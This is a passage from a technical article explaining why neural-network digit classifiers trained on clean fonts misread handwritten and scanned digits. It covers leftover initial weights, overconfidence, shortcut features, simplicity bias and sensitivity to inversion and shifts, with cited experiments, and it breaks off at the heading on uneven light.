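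A classifier's updates also shrink as its error falls, so once the network classifies the rendered digits confidently using the high-variance directions, it may never fully learn the directions it learns more slowly. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) reports a related pattern in networks with one hidden layer, where two components dominate the gradient of the input weights. One aligns with the strongest direction in the data, and the other with a combination of the data and the current errors.

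More training doesn't necessarily help. He and colleagues considered inputs that vary only by faint random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, unrelated to the label. In $N$ training examples, this noise will correlate slightly with the label by chance, and the best-fitting weight on it is typically about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, bringing that weight down to 1 takes roughly 10,000 examples. Training can therefore give a direction with very little variance a larger misleading weight than it had at the start.

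Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much of a digit classifier its training does not affect. They trained a network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 4,810 parameters on small images of handwritten digits until the loss was close to zero. They calculated how a slight change in the initial parameters would alter the final ones. In about 3,000 of the 4,810 independent directions, the change was almost exactly the same after training.

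Moving the final weights along these directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for held-out digits. On images of white noise, the effect was about as large as for other directions, and on digits with inverted colours it was no longer far smaller. Training on shuffled labels produced largely the same directions, while training on white noise instead of digits nearly eliminated them. So the variety of the inputs, much more than their labels, determines which directions training leaves nearly unchanged. However, inversion and white noise are extreme changes, and the experiment did not test how much these directions matter when a network trained on fonts is given handwriting.

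Two networks that start from different random weights can therefore agree on every rendered digit but disagree on handwritten ones. This may partly explain why results varied between Maton and colleagues' runs with 6,000 font images, although other random parts of training could also have caused the variation.

### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, so each step also multiplies every weight by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$. Nothing opposes this shrinking in the frozen directions. Melamed and colleagues show that after $T$ steps the leftover weights are $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ times their initial size. With a step size of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.0005, they fall to 37% after 20,000 steps and to 1% after about 92,000. Random noise in the training images has a similar effect because it acts as a penalty on large weights.

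With enough training steps, weight decay would greatly reduce the influence of the 100 stray pixels, but it would not help the network recognize the bar that moved by two pixels. The unit doesn't respond to that bar because it has learned no weights at the new position, and shrinking the random weights there only brings the response closer to zero. To read the bar as a 1, the network needs either training images with bars in that position or a design that applies the same weights at every position.

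### Unseen patches in convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, the gradient of a 5 by 5 filter is a weighted sum of all the 5 by 5 patches in the training images. A 28 by 28 image contains 576 such patches, so ten images supply 5,760, many of them blank, for a filter with only 25 weights. Curves and corners at different angles probably span all 25 dimensions, in which case no direction in the first layer's weights stays frozen during training.

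What the training images can lack is kinds of patches. Clean fonts have smooth edges and even ink, so patches with speckle, paper texture or the ragged edge of a pen stroke are rare or absent. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, worked out how the statistics of patches shape the filters in a simplified convolutional network without nonlinear functions. If $\lambda_i^2$ is the average squared strength of pattern $i$ in the training patches, the filters' learned sensitivity to it after $t$ steps is proportional to

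$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

The factor from linear regression appears again, with $\lambda_i^2$ in place of $v$. For a very weak pattern, the expression is close to $\eta t\lambda_i$, so the filters learn almost nothing about it and respond to it mainly through their initial weights.

The formula also fitted the first layers of ordinary nonlinear networks trained on photographs. Networks with different random initial weights ended up with nearly the same sensitivities (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), and training on random labels gave similar ones (0.90 to 0.96). But when Chowers and Weiss kept the first layer's random filters fixed and trained only the rest, deep networks still performed about as well on data from the same source. Poorly trained first-layer filters therefore don't necessarily limit a network's accuracy, at least on data from that source.

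The later layers have a similar problem. The gradient of their weights is a weighted sum of their input features, so if a feature is zero at some position for every image throughout training, the weights leading from it never change. The filters respond normally to the straight strokes and corners of an open-topped 4, but the final layers may not have been trained on that combination. Convolution lets the network reuse what it has learned about strokes in new places, but it doesn't determine which new arrangements of strokes are still a 4. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their theorems extend to convolutional networks.

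### Why misread digits can get high confidence

A network's confidence is the largest of its ten softmax probabilities, so it depends only on how far that digit's logit is above the others. A logit of 4 against nine logits of 0 gives a probability of $e^4/(e^4+9)$, or 86%. Doubling all the logits raises this to 99.7% without changing the predicted digit or the logits' relative sizes.

Clean training data encourage large logits. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its logits. Ambiguous digits would counteract this, because confident errors raise the loss sharply, but clean fonts contain few of them. If a handwritten 4 with a closed top matches the features of a printed 9, it may get the same large logit as a real 9.

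Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can even approach 100% as an input moves away from the data. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply all of its pixels by a growing number $\alpha$. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the logit of digit $k$ is

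$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

The logit of the digit with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds the others by an amount that grows linearly with $\alpha$, so that digit's probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two digits have identical $v_k$ in that region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfidence, does not prevent it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes changing the network by adding an extra class whose probability dominates far from the data.

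Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum value and $\alpha$ cannot grow without limit. Handwritten digits also don't differ from printed ones by a large scaling factor. But the limit on pixel values doesn't keep confidence low. For a network trained on MNIST, they scaled each random noise image by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, and the median factor was 1.5. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid range, 98.7% of them still got more than 95% confidence.

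### Measured confidence on unfamiliar images

Two groups have published the average confidence of MNIST-trained networks on images that are not digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a fully connected network in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network with weight decay.

| Images | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Hein and colleagues |
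|---|---|---|
| Letters and other characters | 86–92% | 82% |
| Clothing | Not tested | 65% |
| Greyscale photographs | 87% | 49% |
| Random noise | 83–91% | 46% |

The lower figures in the second column are consistent with weight decay and convolution reducing the influence of leftover weights, but they don't prove it, because the two groups also used different noise and training settings. Confidence in both columns is far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty. Hein and colleagues' network averaged 99% confidence on MNIST test digits, so its confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but it fell least on letters, which look most like digits. Some of its confidence on letters is reasonable, because a handwritten O is hard to tell from a zero.

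Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give every class equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence dropped from 65% to 24% on images of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on letters. For a network trained on fonts, handwriting is presumably more like the letters than the clothing, so this method might do little to prevent confident misreadings.

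In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained versions of LeNet on MNIST's handwritten digits, then tested them on digits rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell for every version. Some were well calibrated on ordinary test digits, meaning that about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence were right, but this did not guarantee calibration on the altered ones. An engineer who adjusts a network's confidence using held-out fonts therefore can't assume that the adjustment will suit handwriting.

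A network trained with stochastic variational inference, which finds a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate on ordinary test digits. But it was less confident than the others on heavily shifted digits and less often confidently wrong. This may be because the ranges stay wide for weights that the training images leave undetermined, which makes predictions that depend on those weights less certain. On photographs, Ovadia and colleagues got the best results under larger shifts by averaging the predictions of several networks that started from different random weights, and five networks provided most of the gain.

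Instead of a single digit, a program can output a set of digits that is supposed to contain the right one 95% of the time. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) tested such sets using the same MNIST predictions. All seven methods still reached 95% when the digits were rotated by 15 degrees. At larger rotations, every method's sets missed the right digit more often, and variational inference was the only method whose average set size reflected the size of the shift.

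There is also evidence that networks become less confident as images become less like those they were trained on. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions tend to move towards the best guess possible without seeing the image. For ten equally common digits, that guess is a 10% probability for each. They saw this with rotated MNIST digits and on eight other datasets, but adversarial inputs were an exception.

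Kang and colleagues' explanation fits the example of the moved bar. Training images produce features that line up with the learned weights, and features from unfamiliar images line up less well. The signal then weakens from layer to layer until the constants in the network largely determine the output. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers pixel values that keep growing, while Kang and colleagues studied images of roughly normal brightness, which is closer to the change from fonts to handwriting. But a moderately unusual digit can still overlap strongly with the wrong template, and the network can then be confidently wrong about it. Its predictions drift towards 10% for each digit only when images are much more unusual.

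### Using low confidence to find errors

If errors tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, a program can pass its least confident cases to a person. A common measure of how well this works is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Confidence scores assigned at random would give an AUROC of about 50%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network misread 1.69% of the test digits, and its confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 97%. Its average confidence on the misread digits was still 86%, so lower confidence indicated an error only because the network was even more confident about nearly all the other digits. When new images differ from the source data, confidence may also fall on digits that the network reads correctly, and a threshold chosen on the source data will then flag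 too many correct answers or miss too many errors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that detecting failures becomes considerably harder when familiar classes change in appearance.

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild alterations, including small rotations, blur and added noise. In every family of models, the consistency score was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors on clean images. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

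They also proved why the two methods overlap so much. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits and $\Delta$ the change in all the logits after an alteration. The label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

If a small rotation changes the logits by a distance of 1, only digits with a gap of 1.41 or less between their top two logits can get a new label. A handwritten 4 that the network labels a 9 with a gap of 4 would keep that label after the rotation, so the check would miss the confident errors that matter most. The consistency score outperformed the logit gap on photographs with added noise, where the gap was misleading, but not on other kinds of shift.

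A more promising approach uses information that the confidence score discards. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) start from the fact that confidence is a single number computed from many features. In one of their networks, 767 of the 768 directions in which the features can change slightly have no immediate effect on the confidence. Their method takes an image's features and removes the main directions of variation among the training features. It then measures how far the remainder is from the remainders of training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence.

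Shin and Kim tested the method on photographs under 385 combinations of network and shift. By their main measure, it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382. The gains were largest for natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects, and for networks whose confidence was already a poor guide. For two networks with the same design, the gains were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. In a network trained on clean fonts, this kind of distance might mark most handwriting as unusual, including many digits the network reads correctly.

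## Which features a network relies on when many would do

Leftover random weights cause errors when an image contains patterns that the training images lacked, but the features a network did learn can also cause errors. Clean digits differ in several ways at once, such as outline, amount of ink and position of corners, and a network can classify them perfectly using only some of these differences. If it relies on differences that handwriting doesn't preserve, it will misread handwriting.

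### The seven-segment display

Calculators and digital clocks draw each digit with up to seven bars, called segments. The usual labels are a (top), b (upper right), c (lower right), d (bottom), e (lower left), f (upper left) and g (middle). In the table, 1 means a segment is on. The last column leaves out c and d.

| Digit | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | Code from a, b, e, f, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
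| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11110 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 01000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11001 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01011 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10011 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10111 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11000 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11111 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11011 |
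| 7 with a crossbar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11001 |

The ten digits all have different codes in the last column, so a classifier can ignore segments c and d and still identify every digit correctly. It can't ignore any of the other five segments, because each is the only difference between some pair of digits. For example, only a separates 1 from 7, and only g separates 0 from 8.

Many people write a 7 with a bar through the stem, which corresponds to segments a, b, c and g. Without c and d, this crossed 7 and a 3 have the same code. Any classifier that ignores those two segments and reads the standard 3 correctly must therefore read the crossed 7 as a 3, an error that no test on clean digits would reveal.

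A crossed 7 differs from the plain 7 only in segment g and from the 3 only in segment d. A classifier that compares all seven segments and picks the closest digit therefore has a tie between 7 and 3. People read the shape as a 7 because they know that the bar is optional, but the ten codes don't include that information.

Seven segments can form 128 patterns. The training data fix the labels of ten, and a rule can assign any of the ten digits to each of the other 118, so training returns one of $10^{118}$ rules that all label clean digits perfectly.

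The choice can depend on the network's initial weights. Suppose a classifier without hidden layers learns only to tell the plain 3 from the plain 7. Segments d and g are both on in the 3 and both off in the 7, so each step of gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount, and any initial difference between the two weights remains. After long training, the crossed 7 scores about midway between the two digits. Whether the classifier reads it as a 3 or a 7 depends mostly on whether d or g started with the larger weight.

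Adding one training image removes much of this freedom. If the training set includes a crossed 7 labeled 7, a perfect classifier has to use d, because no other feature separates that image from the 3. Whether a real training set contains such images depends on who wrote the digits, and crossed sevens are more common in one of NIST's collections than in another.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data, such as the number of lit segments. The digits 1, 7, 4 and 8 have two, three, four and seven lit segments, and no other digit shares those counts. A crossed 7 has four, so a classifier that relied on the count would read it as a 4, while one that ignored segments c and d would read it as a 3. In digits from a single font, the amount of ink is the same kind of shortcut, because it is identical in every copy of a digit.

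Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could also have separated the stars and moons described earlier by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended feature. The fully connected network used position, which the researchers say the design of a convolutional network would have prevented.

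In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added one pixel to the left edge of each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, made no errors on the training images. When the researchers removed the pixel, the network misread 73.8% of the digits, although the handwriting was unchanged. In another version, they gave each digit its own kind of background texture during training. When they then paired textures and digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

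They attribute part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Once the extra pixel identifies the digit with near certainty, training with this loss does little to make the network learn the digit's shape. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the digit from the features that the main classifier doesn't use. The network is trained to make this second classifier fail, which pushes information about the digit into the logits. With the same network design, the new loss lowered the error rate on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. The larger improvement that the paper highlights, about 38 percentage points, comes from a comparison with the ResNet, which has a different design.

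*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the texture test with ten ways of representing an image, from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks. A simple classifier trained on these representations to identify textured digits averaged 98.7% accuracy when the texture matched the digit and 0.5% when the texture belonged to a different digit. The second figure is far below chance, so the classifier was relying on the texture, and good general-purpose features didn't prevent this.

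A test that sets two cues against each other shows which the network favours, but the network may have learned something about the other too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed shape, texture or colour from photographs and measured the loss of accuracy. They found convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had described a strong reliance on texture. Clean digits have no texture, so local shape is probably the more relevant cue for them too. For instance, a network might identify a printed 4 by the sharp corner at its top, which an open handwritten 4 lacks.

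### The preference for simple features

When several features predict the label, networks tend to use the one that allows the simplest rule. Researchers call this simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in several bands along it.

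Their best-known experiment used images with an MNIST digit in the top half and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in the bottom half. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. The researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified new images perfectly. Replacing the photographs with random ones from either class left the logits essentially unchanged, but replacing the digits at random reduced accuracy to chance. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

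A network can prefer a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the alternatives. In one artificial dataset, a single threshold feature gave the right answer 95% of the time, while each of many seven-band features was right every time. Fully connected networks ignored the banded features and scored about 95% on new data. After the researchers removed the threshold feature, the same kind of network learned the banded ones and scored 100%. Averaging several networks didn't solve the problem, because each relied on the same simple feature.

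The shape of the digit was the simple feature in the combined images, but in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment it was the complex one and the extra pixel was simple. Whether a network relies on digit shape therefore depends on what else in the image predicts the label. Telling a 0 from a 1 is also especially easy, since the centre of the image is usually blank for a 0 and inked for a 1.

Later work has confirmed the preference and shown that it can be changed:

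- *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten digits, each paired with one kind of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digits.
- *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found the same with the standard ReLU function. When the researchers replaced ReLU with functions optimised for one half of the image or the other, the network's preference shifted accordingly. It still learned the photographs less well than a network trained without the competing digits.
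- *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared optimisers on images where the digit was right 95% of the time and the photograph always. Its results challenge the common view that plain gradient descent generalises better than Adam on images.
- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the original task and got networks to use the photographs, by treating the top-ranked components of what they had learned as the important features.

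In the XOR problem, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that if a third input predicts the label fairly well by itself, gradient descent learns that input first. The network then fails to learn the XOR rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. Some digits pose a similar problem, because the meaning of one stroke depends on another. For example, a middle bar in the seven-segment display fits a 3 if segment d is on and a crossed 7 if it is off.

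*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on photographs of textured materials learned from a few coarse patterns of light and dark, even though the fine detail predicted the labels better. If digit classifiers do the same, they might neglect the small gaps and stroke ends that distinguish some handwritten digits.

### How the amount of data affects the choice

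Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule leaves the label uncertain. For $N$ images, the total cost is

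$$J = L + N H$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $H$ the average number of extra bits per label. A shortcut has a small $L$, while a rule based on the digit's shape has a larger $L$ but may have a smaller $H$. The shape rule becomes cheaper when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{H_{\text{shortcut}} - H_{\text{shape}}}$$

Suppose the shape rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shortcut takes 200 bits and leaves 0.6. The shape rule then takes 4,800 more bits to describe but leaves 0.4 fewer bits of uncertainty per label, so the network should switch to it at about 4,800 / 0.4 = 12,000 images.

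Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digits' colours partly predicted the answer. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and switched to shape when trained on more. Across many versions of the task, including some with other features, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually rather than all at once. The theory also assumes that features are easy to separate, and the strokes of a digit are not.

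If a shortcut is right for every clean rendered digit, it leaves no more uncertainty than the shape rule does, so the formula's denominator is zero. Adding more such digits then can't make the network switch to the shape rule; that takes images on which the shortcut fails. This fits the corrected results of Maton and colleagues, where many more images from the same fonts hardly improved accuracy on MNIST.

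More training data can even make a network rely less on a digit's shape. In another version of the task, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks, which helped predict the answer but took many examples to learn. Reliance on shape was highest at a moderate number of images, then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. A large set of rendered digits might give a network enough examples to learn the quirks of particular fonts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

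### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently on other data. They distinguish this from cases where the best score on the source data requires a shortcut. For example, a network that diagnoses skin cancer may gain accuracy by detecting the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Clean digits don't require a shortcut, because a network that read them as people do would also score 100%. Training therefore doesn't penalise the right rule, but it doesn't favour it over the wrong ones either.

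Researchers trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the initial weights. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two of the networks gave different labels 51% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

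The seed therefore matters, but it can't explain the drop itself, because all 50 networks lost more than 50 points on the pixelated images and the differences between them were far smaller. The 50 seeds also don't cover all the rules that would fit the data. Every network had the same design, loss function and optimiser, so they probably tended to learn similar rules. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative.

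If an engineer trains many networks from different random seeds and keeps the best one, whether it also does well on new images depends on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's label provably stays the same under small changes to the image. Networks' results on two test sets had correlations of at least 0.97 for MNIST, but as low as 0.31 for a set of images of Mars. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds should raise the evidence required to call one training method better than another.

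### Missing data or built-in preferences

The classifier may fail on handwriting because its training data lack the images that would rule out bad rules. It may also fail because networks tend to learn bad rules even when better ones fit the training data. Experiments that change one factor and hold the other fixed support both explanations.

Changing only the data makes a large difference. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the banded features once the simple one was removed, and Helali and colleagues nearly halved their error rate on cheques by rotating and stretching the fonts. Changing only the learner, as with Jacobsen and colleagues' new loss or the replacements for ReLU, also helps. But changing which features a learner prefers can't supply every fact missing from its data. The ten seven-segment codes alone give a learner no evidence that a 7 can have a bar through its stem. If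 it reads a crossed 7 correctly, the reason must be its design, earlier experience or luck.

People seem to need much less data. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed 40 adults one handwritten example of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for guessing. A convolutional network trained on 30 other alphabets was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a version designed for this task was wrong 8.0% of the time.

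The researchers' own program had an error rate of 3.3%. It represents a character as a sequence of pen strokes with relations between them, such as a second stroke that starts at the end of the first. It learns from other alphabets which strokes are common and how much they vary between attempts. Given a new character, it infers how someone might have drawn it, then checks how well the same movements, with some variation, could produce each candidate. Its error rate rose to 11.0% without what it had learned about variation between attempts, and to 14.0% when it had to treat each character as a single stroke.

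Adults have looked at shapes and handwriting for years, so they didn't learn from one example in the way that a network with random initial weights would. Lake and colleagues partly addressed this by cutting the models' earlier training to five alphabets. Their program's error rate was still about 4%, but the convolutional network's rose to between 22% and 24%. So a learner with the right built-in structure can manage with much less experience. However, the program's earlier training included recordings of pen movements as well as images, and its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. A network trained on fonts doesn't have this knowledge about handwriting.

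Networks have since caught up on similar tests. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists accuracies of 97.6% for a 2018 method and 98.7% for a 2022 method, both with one example and 20 choices. These tests usually mix characters from different alphabets, which makes the choice easier than in the original study, but the results suggest that a network can learn useful preferences from other characters without a programmer building in strokes. Adults also rely on such experience, while *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reserves "true" one-shot learning for systems that start without it.

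Marty and colleagues' theory suggests one way that earlier training on varied images could help. It reduces the extra bits needed to describe a shape rule, so the network can adopt that rule after fewer examples. D'Amour and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A network first trained on a much larger collection of photographs scored 55.5% on the pixelated images instead of 19.7%, though it was also a larger network.

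The comparison with people therefore can't show how much of their advantage is innate. Lake and colleagues suggest testing infants, who can sort objects by sight before they start to draw. Their experiment also differs from the problem of fonts because both the example and the candidates were handwritten. They note that their program doesn't explicitly represent optional parts of a character, such as the crossbar of a 7.

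## Why printed digits in scans and photographs are misread

A network can also misread a printed digit whose font was in its training set, because printing and capture change the image. Ink spreads into the paper, a lens softens the edges, a sensor adds noise, light falls unevenly, and the program that cuts out the digit may include part of its neighbour. A program can reverse some of these changes before classification. Others destroy information or add marks that are hard to separate from the digit, so the network needs training images with the same changes.

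Much of the evidence comes from MNIST digits that researchers altered. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 changes to the MNIST test set and tested a small convolutional network trained on clean MNIST. Its accuracy averaged 91.2% on the altered digits, compared with 99.2% on the unaltered ones. The network had trained on the same kind of handwriting, so the losses come from the changes to the images. The table shows 11 of the 15 changes.

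| Change to the image | Accuracy after training on clean digits | Accuracy after further training on the same change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Moved sideways, up or down | 56.3% | 99.1% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 99.1% |
| Central stripe with inverted pixels | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Zigzag line across the digit | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 99.3% |
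| Blur as if through frosted glass | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Changed size | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Raised brightness | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 99.1% |

The last column shows that the network could learn to handle all of these changes. Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each change to lower accuracy but leave the digit readable to a person, so the figures don't measure how often a classifier misreads real scans.

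### Reversed contrast

If nobody inverts a scan of dark ink on light paper, each pixel value $x_k$ reaches the network as $1 - x_k$. For MNIST, this raises the average pixel value from 0.13 to 0.87. The weighted sum that a filter $w$ computes becomes

$$\sum_k w_k(1 - x_k) = \sum_k w_k - \sum_k w_k x_k$$

If a filter has positive weights on its left half and equally large negative weights on its right half, the weights add up to zero, so inverting the image reverses the sign of the filter's weighted sum. On a normal digit, this filter responds at the right edge of a stroke, where ink ends and background begins. On an inverted digit, ReLU removes that response, and the filter responds at the left edge instead. The edges are still in the image, but the later layers receive combinations of responses that did not occur in training.

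Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, tested a version of LeNet-5 on MNIST digits with light and dark inverted. It read 99.2% of normal digits correctly but only 34.7% of inverted ones, which it too often labelled 4 or 6. When they added shifted and mirrored digits to the training set, accuracy on inverted digits fell to 12.4%, not much better than guessing. They got similar results each time they repeated the experiment.

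Hosseini and colleagues' networks did better on photographs of animals and vehicles, where inversion reduced accuracy from 78–84% to 39–48%. They attribute this to the training photographs, which show the same kinds of object in both light and dark colours. Digits rendered in a single ink colour lack this variety. On traffic signs, inversion reduced a network's accuracy from 98.5% to 12.7%, while the accuracy of ten people given the same task fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%.

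One line of code repairs a plain scan by subtracting every pixel value from 1 if the border is brighter than the middle. This loses no information and needs no retraining. Training on both normal and inverted digits is less exact, and *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images* (2021) reports that it did not necessarily give perfect accuracy on MNIST. But inverting the whole image can't repair a digit that lies partly on a dark band, like the striped digits in the table.

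### Position and size

Moving the digit caused the largest loss in Mu and Gilmer's test, even though the network was convolutional. A convolutional layer's responses move with the digit, but most networks then subsample them, keeping only some of the positions. LeNet-5 halves the width and height of its grid twice, so only shifts by a multiple of four pixels both across and down, one shift in sixteen, move its later responses without otherwise changing them. Even after such a shift, the last layers have separate weights for each position, so they have the same problem as the fully connected network with the shifted bar.

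In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) show how subsampling can make a network change its answer when an image shifts by one pixel. In a version of their example, a network blurs a row of seven pixels, keeps every second value, subtracts 5 and applies ReLU.

| Step | Mark in the fourth pixel | Mark in the third pixel |
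|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Subtract 5 and apply ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

After subsampling, both rows still add up to 8, so a later layer that summed the responses would give the same result for both. But after ReLU, one row has a response and the other has none. So blurring before subsampling, the standard remedy in signal processing, is not always enough in a network with nonlinear functions.

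Azulay and Weiss found that when photographs were shrunk and placed in a black frame, a one-pixel shift changed the label given by networks of that period in up to 30% of cases. All the networks had trained on randomly shifted crops, but this made them robust to shifts mainly in photographs that resembled the training images, where the rate was much lower. Shifting rendered digits during training may likewise help less with captured digits, which look different. Azulay and Weiss also built a network without subsampling that summed its responses over all positions. Shifts never changed its label, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. The extra computation is practical for images as small as MNIST's.

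Newer models still change some labels when an image shifts slightly, though some do so less often than older ones. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel. The label stayed the same 97.6% of the time for DINOv2 and 94.4% for OpenCLIP, both trained on very large image collections, and 94.5% for the older ResNet-50. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigned a vision transformer to avoid the subsampling problem, which raised the share of labels that stayed the same after a whole-pixel shift from 91.4% to 99.5%. In that test, pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other, which is the same as an ordinary shift for a digit with a blank margin.

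A digit reader can avoid most of the problem by repeating MNIST's normalisation. Mu and Gilmer moved and resized MNIST digits that had already been centred and scaled. Centring them again would undo a shift unless part of the digit had left the image, and rescaling would undo most of a change in size. Shifman and Weiss applied the same principle to photographs, using a fixed rule that usually picks the same crop before and after a shift. With this rule and no retraining, DINOv2 gave the same label under every one-pixel shift for 98.8% of photographs, up from 93.5%, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

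### Uneven light

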